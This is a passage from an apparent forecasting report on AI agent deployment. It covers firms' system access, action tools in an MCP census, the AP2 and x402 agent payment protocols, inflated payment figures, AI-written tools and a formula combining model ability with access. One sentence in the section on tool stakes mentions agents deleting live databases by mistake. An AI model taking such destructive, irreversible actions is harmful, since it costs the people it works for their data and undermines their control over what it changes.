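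Weak demand explains less, at least in large firms. Only 9% of the executives PYMNTS surveyed cited the need for clear evidence of a return, and 60% of McKinsey's respondents expected their organisations to increase AI investment in the next year, though about 20% said running costs had limited their use of AI. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* gives demand more weight, arguing that uncertain returns keep many projects in the pilot stage. The flat figure for smaller firms could reflect weak demand or a shortage of people to do the integration work.

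Slow reorganisation fits the earnings data better. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% reported any effect on their organisation's earnings. Nearly three-quarters of the most successful organisations had fundamentally redesigned their workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. The successful group consisted of 92 respondents who assessed their own results, and McKinsey sells advice on reorganising companies.

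Reorganising work can also solve an access problem. If the manufacturer asks suppliers to enter invoices directly into its accounting software, the agent no longer needs the mailbox and has to reach only three systems instead of four. Under the independence assumption, this raises the share of firms that could automate the job from 24% to 34%. Some of the apparent benefit of redesigned workflows may come from reducing the number of systems an agent needs to reach.

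Lack of access probably limits agents most in work that crosses several departments, and least in programming, where the code and its tests are often stored together. The surveys don't show exactly how much lack of access contributes compared with the other causes.

### What to ask a firm

A firm's list of approved connectors is a poor guide to what its agents can reach. It is better to choose a few common processes and ask the people who run them:

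- Which systems, documents and personal knowledge does the process need from start to finish?
- Did an agent reach all of them last month through an ordinary employee's account, or only through an administrator's account in a demonstration?
- Which records can it read, which can it change, and can one agent hold all those permissions at once?
- How many of the employees who do this work have the connections switched on?
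- How long did the last access request take, and who had to approve it?
- Whose identity does the agent use when it runs without an employee present?
- Which data must stay on the firm's premises, and which models can work with it there?
- What do employees still copy between systems by hand?
- Who notices when a connection fails, and how long did the last repair take?

A forecaster who tracks a fixed list of jobs can also record, for a sample of firms, whether an agent in each firm can reach every system a job needs. The forecaster can then measure the share of firms with complete access directly, without multiplying separate access rates and assuming they are independent.

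## Tools that take actions with real-world effects

Action tools determine what an agent can change. For example, an agent that can read every system involved in processing an invoice still can't pay it without a tool that moves money. Forecasters should therefore count action tools separately from tools that only read or analyse.

### Perception, reasoning and action

Stein used a language model to sort the 177,436 tools in the census into three classes. Perception tools read data, for example by searching Ticketmaster for tickets. Reasoning tools analyse data or ideas, for example by working through biomedical research questions. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by sending cryptocurrency through Coinbase. A single server can offer both `read_file` and `edit_file`, so Stein classified each tool separately. Human labellers agreed with the model on 81% of the tools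 they checked.

About 51% of the published tools are for perception, 36% for action and 13% for reasoning. Action tools account for 65% of downloads, however, and reasoning tools for only 3%, perhaps because models can reason with little help from tools.

### How Stein rated the stakes

Stein rated a tool's stakes by the occupations whose workers perform its matching O\*NET task. O\*NET surveys workers on how much their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances, and turns the answers into a score from 0 to 100 for each occupation. Stein treated scores below 50 as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high. By this method, a server for testing software is low-stakes, one for building websites is medium-stakes and one for executing financial trades is high-stakes.

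Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as systems administration. Finance is an exception, because its high-stakes occupations have more action tools than their stakes would predict. But stakes are a very weak predictor overall, explaining only about 3% of the variation in how many action tools an occupation has.

The score also describes the occupation rather than the tool, so it can overstate or understate the tool's stakes. Stein found medical tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions, yet both kinds would get the same rating if they matched the same occupation. A tool that deletes files probably counts as medium-stakes IT work, but Stein cites cases in which agents deleted live databases by mistake.

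### The shift to action tools

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total usage between November 2024 and February 2026, according to Stein's abstract. The paper measures usage by monthly downloads from two package registries, npm and PyPI. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study gives the same final share but a starting share of 24%. The share more than doubled with either starting figure. Neither source explains the difference, but the summary's other figures also differ slightly from the paper's, so it probably used an earlier version of the data.

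Because downloads don't show which tools an agent calls, Stein counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a browser server has 15 tools that click, type or upload and five that read the page. Each installation adds 15 uses of action tools and five of perception tools, even if the agent only reads pages. This method also gives more weight to servers with more tools.

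A few packages can move the 65% figure. Thirteen servers accounted for 79% of the npm downloads, and most of the growth in action tools came from software that controls a browser or a computer. The figure is good evidence that developers increasingly install servers that can act, but it doesn't mean that actions make up 65% of what agents do.

### Files, code and messages

The most routine actions are editing files and running code, which coding agents do constantly. Many mistakes are easy to fix because programmers keep earlier versions of their files and test changes before using them, but a command run on a live system lacks these protections.

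Agents also routinely send messages through at least some services. The calls that Resend and Atlassian report come from working products, not demonstrations. An email to a customer is harder to undo than a change to a Jira item, but each counts as one action in the totals.

### Purchases, bookings and contracts

The card company Visa distinguishes two kinds of buying by agents. In one, an agent acts for a person, for example by booking a flight or managing a subscription, and usually pays by card. In the other, one program pays another a fraction of a cent for data or computing. Public records cover only some of the second kind, so nobody outside the companies involved can say how many flights or hotel rooms agents book. Contracts are even harder to count. Stein found servers that generate legal documents, but this doesn't show whether agents sign contracts.

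Payment tools are easier to track. According to the institute's summary of Stein's study, the number of MCP servers able to execute payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 in January 2026. Many of them handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse. The full paper reports 47 such servers in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, about 34 times as many. The total number of public tools grew 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools seem to have grown at about the same rate as public tools overall.

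The count of 1,578 servers may include some that can't complete a payment. Stein graded servers on a scale that starts with reading a payment history and goes on to creating a payment link, paying through a company such as Stripe, and sending money directly on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). Stein describes the 1,578 servers as able to execute payments in the text, but as having any tools for payments in the chart's caption.

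### How an agent pays

Two of the current protocols solve different parts of the problem. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is mainly about proving that the user authorised a purchase. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops open standards, and has added purchases that an agent completes while the user is away. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the user allows. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that a mandate starts as "open" and becomes "closed" once the details of the purchase are fixed. An order for printer paper would go like this:

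1. The user signs open mandates that state the goal, the budget and the permitted payment methods, say paper for less than $50 on a company card.
2. The agent chooses a product, and the shop fixes the contents and price of the order.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that exact order, using a digital key that the open mandates authorise. If the user is present, the user approves the order instead.
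4. The shop receives the mandate for the order. The card network, the shop's payment processor and the company that holds the user's card details receive the mandate for the payment.
5. They check the mandates, and the network moves the money.

The mandates record what the user agreed to, but Eco notes that AP2 doesn't establish who the agent is, which takes a separate protocol. AP2 was also little used as of July 2026, when Lumar's *AP2*, a page that tracks web standards for agents, still described the protocol's adoption as early pilots.

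The other protocol, x402, is for small payments between programs. It uses the same "Payment Required" code that Cloudflare uses to charge crawlers. If an agent needs a database lookup that costs one cent, the payment works as follows:

1. The owner puts money in the agent's digital wallet and can set a budget and an expiry date.
2. The agent requests the data. The server replies with the code, the price and the payment methods it accepts.
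3. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount, usually in USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one US dollar. It then repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server asks a third party called a facilitator to check the authorisation.
5. The facilitator submits the transfer to a blockchain and pays the network fee. According to Cloudflare, it never holds the money itself.
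6. The server returns the data with a receipt.

Nobody has to approve each payment. The owner controls spending in advance by setting how much money the wallet holds and what limits apply.

### How much agents pay

Slides from OSS Korea's *x402 Open Payments. Open Governance* (2026) show 75 million x402 transactions worth $24 million in 30 days. But the part of the exchange that identifies a payment as x402 happens off the blockchain. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the blockchain shows only an authorised USDC transfer, which looks the same whether or not x402 was involved.

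Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) shows that the total value of transfers can be a misleading measure of agent payments. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, counted every transfer of the type x402 uses on five blockchains in August 2026. About 88% of the money went through a single contract that moves funds between blockchains and has nothing to do with agents. The number of payments was also misleading, because 83% of the payments that Bitquery attributed to agents came from two sources. One was a wallet on Base, a blockchain built by Coinbase, that had paid the same address about three times a second for 52 days. The other was a group of addresses on another blockchain that passed one-cent payments around. Excluding both left about 2.2 million payments a month.

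People can also inflate the totals cheaply, because the facilitator pays the fees. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. The researchers traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went. In 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group. In another 64%, the payer and the recipient belonged to the same linked group of wallets. The remaining 15% reached someone outside any group the researchers could identify. Generating all the payments would have cost about $356,000 in fees.

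Ling and colleagues put the value of independent trade between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only money sent from outside any linked group to a service listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. The higher figure counts everything they couldn't prove was fictitious, so it probably includes a good deal of activity that isn't real trade.

It is still unclear whether an AI agent or an ordinary script made the payment. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This cut the total from $52.7 million to $25.6 million. Hodge then applied two tests to the remaining payers. The looser test required payments that varied in size and averaged less than a dollar. The stricter test also required months of activity and either an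 entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. Payers who passed the stricter test accounted for 0.6% of the remaining money, or roughly $150,000, and those who passed the looser test accounted for 7.5%, or roughly $1.9 million.

| Source | Payments covered | Total before filtering | Total after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | $0.2–20.3 million, possibly independent trade |
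| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | $52.7 million | $0.15–1.9 million, probably by agents |
| Visa | x402, May 2025 to April 2026 | Not given | $15.0 million, without known test traffic or fake trades |

Visa's filter removes the least and addresses the easiest question. Hodge's tests come closest to measuring what a forecaster wants to know, but they exclude an agent that buys the same service at the same price every day, as many business agents may do. Even if Hodge missed nine-tenths of the money agents spend, the total since May 2025 would be at most about $19 million.

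CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that the monthly volume of these payments, adjusted for artificial activity, had fallen 77% from its peak of $5.15 million in November 2025. The number of payment servers was still rising in early 2026, so supply grew during at least part of the decline in use.

The catalogue of services shows the same gap. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings on Base in June 2026, but they shared only 811 payment addresses. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had received at least $10. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, 474 still responded with a request for payment. AgentMarketIndex's much longer list of x402 services probably has the same weakness.

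These figures don't include shopping by card, where a single flight can cost more than 10,000 data lookups combined. Low x402 volume is evidence that programs rarely buy from one another in this way, but it is weak evidence of how often agents buy things for people.

### Robots and laboratories

Agents can control physical machines through the same kind of server. Soria Parra and Delimarsky describe ROS MCP, which connects an agent to robots that run the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of software for controlling robots. A person can then use ordinary language to direct anything from a robot dog to an industrial machine, without changing the robot's code. They also describe Stack-chan, a small desk robot that acts as its own MCP server.

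These examples show that the connection works, but they come from an anniversary article that celebrates inventive projects. The article gives no figures for how many robots agents control or how often they complete a job. A working connection also doesn't show how the system stops a machine when the agent makes a mistake, which a factory operator would want to know.

Remotely operated laboratories, where automated equipment runs experiments that scientists order over the internet, could give agents another way to act on the physical world. Stein's classification groups laboratory tools with robotic arms as "physical extensions". There seem to be no published figures on how many experiments agents run in these laboratories, or how many of those a scientist approves first. Until such figures exist, a forecaster should treat both robots and laboratories as demonstrated but not routine.

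### What a count of action tools leaves out

The number of action tools can be a poor guide to what agents can change, since a thousand connectors for editing documents could add less than permission to use one browser. A connector for one bank adds one or two action tools and lets an agent pay from accounts at that bank. With a browser and the user's login, an agent can pay from an account at any bank whose website allows the agent, cancel a lease or file a tax return. A census would count the browser as one server with a few tools for clicking and typing, which a classifier would probably match to IT work. Stein acknowledges that the method can't track what agents do with general-purpose tools.

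The count also doesn't show whether an agent may use a tool without a person's approval. An agent that prepares a payment for a clerk to approve has the same payment tool as one that sends the money itself. Stein points out that an agent's autonomy depends on how its owner sets it up, not on which tools it has. In Pan and colleagues' survey, which Stein cites, 68% of those who deployed agents typically allowed them at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

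Having a person approve a payment costs proportionally more when the payment is small. CryptoSlate estimates that each confirmation costs 3 to 10 cents of a person's time at $25 an hour, several times the price of a one-cent lookup. At the same rate, spending two minutes checking a $4,000 invoice costs only 83 cents. Owners therefore have good reason to let agents make tiny payments within a budget but to keep approving large ones themselves. Responsibility for mistakes also matters more as payments get larger, and Visa says existing law doesn't clearly settle whether it lies with the user, the company that ran the agent, the company that built the model or the shop.

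A forecaster can handle this by recording two rates for each job that ends in an action: how often the agent finishes it alone, and how often the agent prepares it correctly for a person to approve. For the invoice job, the second rate could rise to nearly 100% while the first stays at zero, because the manufacturer's rules require a signature.

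## Tools written by AI, and what they do to a trend

Programmers increasingly use coding agents to write MCP servers, so the supply of tools now depends partly on how good the models are. Adding a tool trend to a model trend can therefore count some progress twice, just as adding software gains to model gains can. The size of the error depends on how many tools exist only because AI helped write them.

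### How much of the supply AI helped to write

In a summary for the UK AI Security Institute, Stein reports signs of AI help in 29% of MCP servers, which contain 38% of the tools. Among new servers, the share with these signs rose from 6% in January 2025 to 55% in January 2026. Claude Code accounted for 66% of the servers co-authored by AI, and Cursor and GitHub Copilot for 10% each. The full paper gives slightly lower totals, 28% of servers and 36% of tools, and a share of 62% among new servers in February 2026.

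The paper's counts imply that AI-assisted servers have an average of 11.7 tools, compared with 8.1 for other servers. Coding agents may make it easier to add extra tools, or programmers may use agents more often when building large services. The figures don't show how much of the code AI wrote, and a person may still have chosen the service and designed the tools.

### How the detection works

Stein searched each project's GitHub records for four signs:

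- a line in a commit message that credits a coding agent as co-author, which many agents add automatically
- a configuration file for a coding agent, such as `CLAUDE.md`
- a change submitted from a known AI account, such as Copilot's
- a mention of an AI coding tool in a commit message or pull request

A server counts as AI-assisted if it shows at least one sign of AI use. The AI-assisted share of new servers is based only on signs from a project's first 30 days, so a server that someone wrote by hand doesn't count as assisted if its owner starts using Claude Code a year later.

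The method can overcount. A configuration file shows that someone set up a coding agent, but the agent may not have written the server. Mentions are the least reliable sign, especially here, because many MCP servers are meant for use with Claude Code. A message saying that a server now works with Claude Code could count as evidence of AI help. In a sample of 55 flagged projects, 37 had mentions and only 26 had co-author lines.

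The method can also miss AI help. Code that a programmer copies from a chatbot leaves no sign, and combining several commits into one can hide the co-author line.

Stein compared the method with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on the documentation of 197 projects. Pangram flagged 85 projects and Stein's method flagged 55, but both flagged only 24 of the same projects, about as many as expected by chance if the methods were unrelated. The comparison doesn't support the labels on individual projects, but it doesn't refute them either, because people can use AI for only the documentation or only the code. At least one method flagged 59% of the projects, so AI help may be much more common than Stein's totals suggest.

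The rise from 6% to 55% probably overstates how much programmers' behaviour changed. Programmers who copied code from a chatbot in January 2025 left no sign that AI had written it, while those who used Claude Code a year later often did.

### Generating a server from an API's specification

Software can also generate a whole server from an OpenAPI specification, a file that describes an API's operations, their inputs and how callers log in. Mastouri and colleagues built a program called AutoMCP that does this in five steps:

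1. It reads the specification and, if available, the vendor's public documentation.
2. It applies fixed rules to find conflicts between the two, such as a missing login method or an incomplete web address. GPT-4.1 checks each suspected defect and writes the smallest correction that would repair it.
3. It removes types of operation that human developers usually leave out, such as deletions and changes to access rights.
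4. It merges some pairs of operations. For example, one tool can either list all invoices or fetch a single invoice.
5. It writes the code and input schema for each remaining tool and leaves blanks for keys and passwords, which a person has to fill in.

The researchers first generated servers from 77 specifications without the repairs, filtering or merging. Of the 2,190 operations they tried, 76% worked, rising to 94.2% after the repairs.

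Failures usually affected a whole service, because one error in the login method can break every tool. None of the 151 Stripe operations or 81 GitHub operations worked at first, but all worked after the repairs. These two services account for more than half of the improvement. The share of services with no failures rose less, from 77% to 87%. The repairs also broke some tools in three services that had worked before.

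The test left out operations that needed a paid subscription or an account the researchers couldn't get, so the 94.2% applies only where access is available. The researchers also told Claude which tool to call and what values to enter. An agent without that help might struggle to find the right tool among so many. Filtering and merging removed only 24% of the tools overall, and GitHub still had 789, compared with 51 in GitHub's own server.

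Most of AutoMCP's success doesn't depend on advanced models. An ordinary program wrote the tools that achieved 76%, and GPT-4.1, now an old model, helped with the repairs. Yet only about 4.5% of the official servers in the study, from a July 2025 list, had been generated from a specification. Vendors may have preferred to select the operations themselves, which would fit the study's finding that official servers cover only part of each API. Writing the code was therefore probably not the main obstacle to official connectors.

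### Tools made during a task

An agent can also write a tool when it needs one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical process. The agent looks for a suitable tool in its library and drafts a new one if it finds none. It tests the draft on a few cases in a sandbox, then uses the tool if it works or asks a person for help if it doesn't. An agent checking invoices could, for example, write a converter for a warehouse's unusual delivery files and test it on three deliveries with known contents.

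Researchers have built several versions of this process. *MCP-Zero* (2025) describes Alita, an agent that searches the web for code, copies projects from GitHub and turns them into the tools it lacks. In *SEARL* (2026), the agent starts with a tool that creates other MCP tools and runs them immediately. The system discards failed attempts and saves the other tools for later tasks, along with a record of how the subtasks depend on one another.

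Many tools made this way disappear when the task ends. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) criticizes several earlier systems for this and proposes a permanent library that merges similar tools and removes unneeded ones.

A census of public servers would miss these temporary tools. Stein points out that AI could increase the number of public tools by making them easier to write, or reduce it by letting agents make their own. If agents become good at making their own, the public count could stop growing while deployed agents keep becoming more capable. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents make their own tools in ordinary use.

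### How much growth AI help could explain

Stein's percentages allow a rough estimate of how much AI help could have increased the output of new servers. Suppose programmers published 100 servers in January 2025, six of them with AI help. If they again published 94 without help in January 2026, those would be 45% of the total, because the assisted share was now 55%. The total would be about 209, so monthly output would have grown by a factor of 2.1. The general formula is:

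*growth = (1 − a) / (1 − b)*

Here *a* is the assisted share at the start and *b* is the assisted share at the end.

The calculation assumes that unassisted output stayed flat and that no assisted server would exist without AI. Some programmers would have written their servers by hand, so 2.1 is an upper bound on the effect of AI help if Stein's shares are correct. If the method missed a lot of AI help, the bound could be higher. For example, true shares of 20% and 75% would raise it to 3.2.

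The monthly repository counts from Chidambaram and colleagues provide a comparison, although they include both MCP servers and applications that use MCP. The table shows how much unassisted output must have changed, calculated by dividing the observed growth by the upper bound.

| Period | New repositories a month | Observed growth | Upper bound for AI help | Change in unassisted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
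| February 2025 to January 2026 | 1,163 to 1,918 | 1.6 times | 2.1 times | 0.8 times |
| February 2025 to March 2026 | 1,163 to 4,026 | 3.5 times | 2.5 times | 1.4 times |

Both rows use Stein's 6% as the starting share, and the second uses the 62% from February 2026 as the final share.

In the first period, unassisted output would have fallen by about a fifth. Many programmers probably switched to coding agents for projects they would have built anyway. New repositories stayed below their April 2025 peak for the rest of that year, even as the assisted share rose. This is evidence, at least for 2025, against the claim in Stein's summary that human developers no longer limit tool creation.

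The surge in early 2026 fits the claim better. AI help could explain all the growth up to March if the assisted share had reached 73% by then. But the surge also followed MCP's move to the Agentic AI Foundation and the launch of the MCP Apps extension. Chidambaram and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. Coding agents may also have made it easier for projects to pass the study's filter, since 50 commits are enough and agents can commit quickly.

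AI help explains little of the growth in Stein's total since January 2025. Removing every tool on a server with detected early AI help would leave about 113,000 tools, still 23 times the January 2025 count. The doubling time would lengthen only from 2.5 to 2.9 months. Undetected AI help could make the difference larger.

### Counting model progress twice

Suppose the share of all jobs that agents can complete rises by 14 percentage points over a year. Better models using existing tools account for 6 of those points. New tools account for the other 8, including 3 from tools that only the year's better models could write.

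A forecaster might estimate the effect of better models from how many more jobs agents completed as models improved. This estimate would be 9 points, including the 3 from tools those models wrote. Adding the full 8 points for new tools would give 17, which counts those 3 points twice.

Testing old and new models with the same tools avoids this error, since it gives a gain of 6 points from the models. Adding the 8 points from tools then gives the correct total as long as both trends continue. But if models stopped improving, new tools would add only 5 points, so a forecaster who changes the model trend also has to change the tool trend.

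Temporary tools can also be counted twice. If a benchmark lets an agent write code, the agent's score already includes the benefit of any tool it makes during the test. Adding a separate allowance for such tools would count that benefit again.

### Separating the two causes

Comparing the growth of tools for services with and without a public specification is one way to tell whether better models or vendors' decisions are driving that growth. Only 42 of the 116 official servers that Mastouri and colleagues studied had a matching OpenAPI specification from the vendor. If the number of tools grew faster for those services than for the other 74, that would suggest that automatic generation matters. Vendors that publish specifications may also be more open to agents, so the comparison should look at how each group's growth changes when coding models improve.

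The dates of vendors' decisions can also help show whether new tools came from wider access or better coding models. Salesforce opened much more of its platform to agents in April 2026. If many new Salesforce tools appeared soon afterwards, without a major improvement in coding models, access was probably the main cause. If tools for a service multiply after a better coding model comes out and the vendor's terms haven't changed, the model is the more likely cause.

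Differences between sectors can also help explain a trend. If a hospital system and a design program have similar APIs, writing a server for either should be about equally easy for a coding agent. Much slower growth in hospital tools would therefore suggest restricted access or weak demand.

A forecaster has to check what the new tools do. Chidambaram and colleagues found that repositories about complying with the EU's AI Act rose from 3 before 2026 to 307 in the first half of 2026. Over the same periods, the combined share for media, email, finance, databases and biomedicine fell from 14.8% to 12.8%. When code is easy to produce, developers can create many projects in one niche without giving agents access to many new services.

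### What models cannot write

Code for a bank connector is useless without the bank's permission and credentials from someone entitled to issue them. An agent might be able to register for a free API key on its own, but a business account may require a contract and proof of identity.

A connector also needs a service to connect to. A model could write a booking system for a small hotel, but agents can't use it to reserve rooms until the hotel agrees to accept bookings through it and keeps the list of available rooms up to date.

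A forecaster can take a fixed list of jobs and record, for each blocked step, whether the agent lacks code, permission or an underlying service. If it lacks only code, the forecaster should estimate when models will be able to write the tool reliably, and not count the same tool again as a separate gain. If it lacks permission, the date when the agent can do the step depends on the vendor or employer, even if a model could write the connector today.

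## Combining model trends and tool trends in one forecast

A forecaster with separate trends for models and tools has to combine them into a single number, the share of jobs that agents complete. A connector helps a lot when an agent has no other way to reach a system, but adds almost nothing when a browser would work just as well, so the forecaster can't simply add the two trends. Two widely used measures of model progress don't show how much weight to give access, because both use tests that provide the agent with whatever access the task requires.

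### What current measures hold fixed

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that this testing organisation updates as it evaluates new models, reports each model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that an agent should complete half the time. To calculate it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people on most of a set of 170 tasks, ran each model about eight times per task and fitted this curve:

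*p = σ(β × (log h − log t))*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent succeeds, *t* is the time people took on the task, and *h* is the model's horizon, the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

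The agents in these tests worked mainly by running Python code and command-line instructions, and had the same resources as the human testers. *Think Fast* (2026) explains that testers on HCAST, the largest group of longer tasks, logged in to the task's container, a closed software environment set up to match the agent's. Employers could not refuse a login and websites could not block a browser, so access stays at 100% in these tests while the models change.

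METR describes its tasks as self-contained and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. It also considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which makes the trend hard to determine for the newest models.

Better agent software doesn't seem to change the time horizon much. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's own simple agent program in 50.7% of statistical resamples, about what chance would produce. GPT-5 did better with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in only 14.5%. But all the programs ran in the same closed environments, so the comparison doesn't show how a change in access would affect an agent.

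The Epoch Capabilities Index covers many more kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks that the research institute combines into one score for each of 264 models. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected result on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. For example, a model with an index of 140 should score 25% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, and one with an index of 150 should score 72%.

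Some benchmarks in the index are plain question sets, while others, such as OSWorld 2.0, give the agent a whole computer. Epoch AI uses each model's highest score across settings, so better software around a model can raise its index score. But the index won't rise when a bank opens its API to agents, because no benchmark tests agents on that bank's API.

About 40% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, contained errors. For its index, Epoch AI rescales those scores so that a perfect model could still reach 100%, which makes sense for comparing models. But if 40% of firms don't let agents into their accounting software, a forecast of deployed capability has to keep those firms in the total and count them as failures.

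### Earlier attempts to separate models from tools

Three earlier studies tried to separate a model's contribution from that of the software around it, but none estimated whether an agent would be allowed to use that software.

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for a task without lowering quality. People and GPT-4 rated tasks and activities from O\*NET as unexposed, exposed to a model alone, or exposed only with additional software built on the model. A model alone was enough for about 15% of tasks. Adding the software, much of which didn't yet exist, raised the share to between 47% and 56%.

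The study's main measure counts a task that needs extra software as half exposed, to allow for the investment involved. This works like an assumed access rate of 50%, though the researchers chose that figure rather than estimating it from data. The ratings are also least reliable at separating tasks a model can handle alone from tasks that need extra software. Human and GPT-4 ratings correlated at 0.65 on whether a task was exposed at all, but at only 0.22 on whether a model alone was enough.

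Eloundou and colleagues gave no dates for any of this. Three years later, Cohere compared their exposure scores with the MCP tools that developers had built and found a correlation of 0.54 across 178 occupations. Exposure therefore accounts for about 29% of the variation in tool coverage, but it did not help predict which parts of a job the tools would cover. The comparison includes only occupations with enough tools to measure, so it leaves out the many for which nobody has built any. The scores are a reasonable guide to where tools will appear, but not to when employers will let agents use them.

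Another approach is to express a tool's value as an amount of model progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) did this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, using the "compute-equivalent gain". They compared a model that had an improvement, such as a new tool, with larger models that lacked it, to estimate how much more training compute the original model would have needed to reach the same score without the improvement. If it would have needed five times as much, the gain is 5.

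Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much computing power, so the tools helped Toolformer more than a 20-fold increase in training computing power would have. Teaching Toolformer to use them took only about 0.1% as much computing power as its original training. On one set of questions, learning to look up answers in a browser helped WebGPT more than a 13-fold increase would have.

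These gains would equal years of model progress. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a 20-fold increase takes more than three years. But the gains were narrow, since a calculator helps only with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that combining several improvements yields less than one would expect from the separate figures, and their results come from models that are now very old.

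The bigger problem is that the conversion fails where access matters most. Davidson and colleagues call the measure "not meaningful" for tasks that no model could do without the added software. A task that requires a login is one example, because training can't supply the login.

Pimpale and colleagues instead made two forecasts for the same benchmarks. They predicted a model's chatbot rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from the rating. The low forecast used a simple agent with a command line, Python and a file editor. The high forecast also used the best results on public leaderboards, where developers had tuned the agent software and often let the model use more computing power on each problem. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, they predicted 54% for simple agents and 87% for the best agents by January 2026. They expected the best agents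 to reach 90% in March 2026 and simple agents in January 2028.

In this forecast, the software around the model therefore improved results as much as about 22 months of model progress. That figure includes more than the effect of tools, because the better agents also had prompts written for the benchmark and more attempts at each problem. Every agent started with the faulty project downloaded and its dependencies installed. Agents have complete access in both forecasts, which differ in how well agents use it.

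METR's later results with Claude Code and Codex suggest that the gap between simple and elaborate agent software may have narrowed. The evidence is limited because METR used different tasks and its standard agents had already gone through some tuning.

### A formula for one job

A simple formula can combine a model's ability with its access. Take the job of checking a supplier's invoice and preparing the payment for a person to approve. In some firms, the agent has working, permitted connectors to every system the job needs. In some of the others, it may use a general-purpose route, such as a browser with a clerk's login. In the rest it has no permitted route. The share of these jobs that agents complete is:

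*D = s × m₁ + (1 − s) × g × m₂*

- *s* is the share of firms with working, permitted connectors for the whole job
- *g* is the share of the remaining firms that allow a general-purpose route
- *m₁* is the agent's success rate with connectors
- *m₂* is its success rate by the general-purpose route

Suppose 20% of firms have the connectors and half of the others let the agent use a browser. The agent succeeds 80% of the time with connectors and 40% of the time in the browser. The connected firms contribute 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 percentage points, and the browser firms contribute 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, which is also 16. The table compares this starting point with three possible changes, and all the values are assumptions.

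| Case | *s* | *g* | *m₁* | *m₂* | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 32% |
| Better model only | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 46% |
| More connectors only | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 56% |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 68% |

The better model adds 14 points and the connectors add 24, but together they add 36 instead of 38. The combined gain is smaller because this model improves more in the browser than with connectors, which makes a connector slightly less valuable. If the model had improved equally in both, the combined gain would have been larger than the sum of the separate gains.

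Connecting one more firm raises the agent's expected success rate there by *m₁ − g × m₂*, since some firms without connectors already let the agent use a browser. The gain is 60 points at the start and 55 with the better model. If every firm allows the general-purpose route (*g* = 1) and the agent does equally well both ways (*m₁* = *m₂*), the gain is zero. Then *D* = *m₁*, so connectors add nothing and a model-only forecast is right. The claim that connectors will stop mattering therefore assumes that both conditions will hold, which a forecaster can check for each job.

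In the formula, permission to use a browser also becomes more valuable as models improve. At the start, letting agents use a browser in every firm would raise the total from 32% to 48%, a smaller gain than from the additional connectors. With the better model, it would raise the total from 46% to 74%, which is more than the connectors would add. A forecaster who expects rapid model progress should therefore pay more attention to rules about browsers and logins than to the number of connectors.

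The assumed gap between 80% and 40% won't suit every job. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, but were growing at similar rates. At one doubling every four months, a 50-fold gap means a lag of about two years. These results date from March 2025, and agents have since become about as good at short tasks in business software through a browser as through a command line. A large gap is more plausible for long jobs in programs that are awkward to use.

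Connectors can also be worse than a browser, as the incomplete open-source MCP servers were in ServiceNow's tests. The formula assumes that an agent uses connectors wherever it has them. If a firm allows both and the browser works better, the forecaster should use the browser's success rate for that firm.

### How a model-only forecast goes wrong

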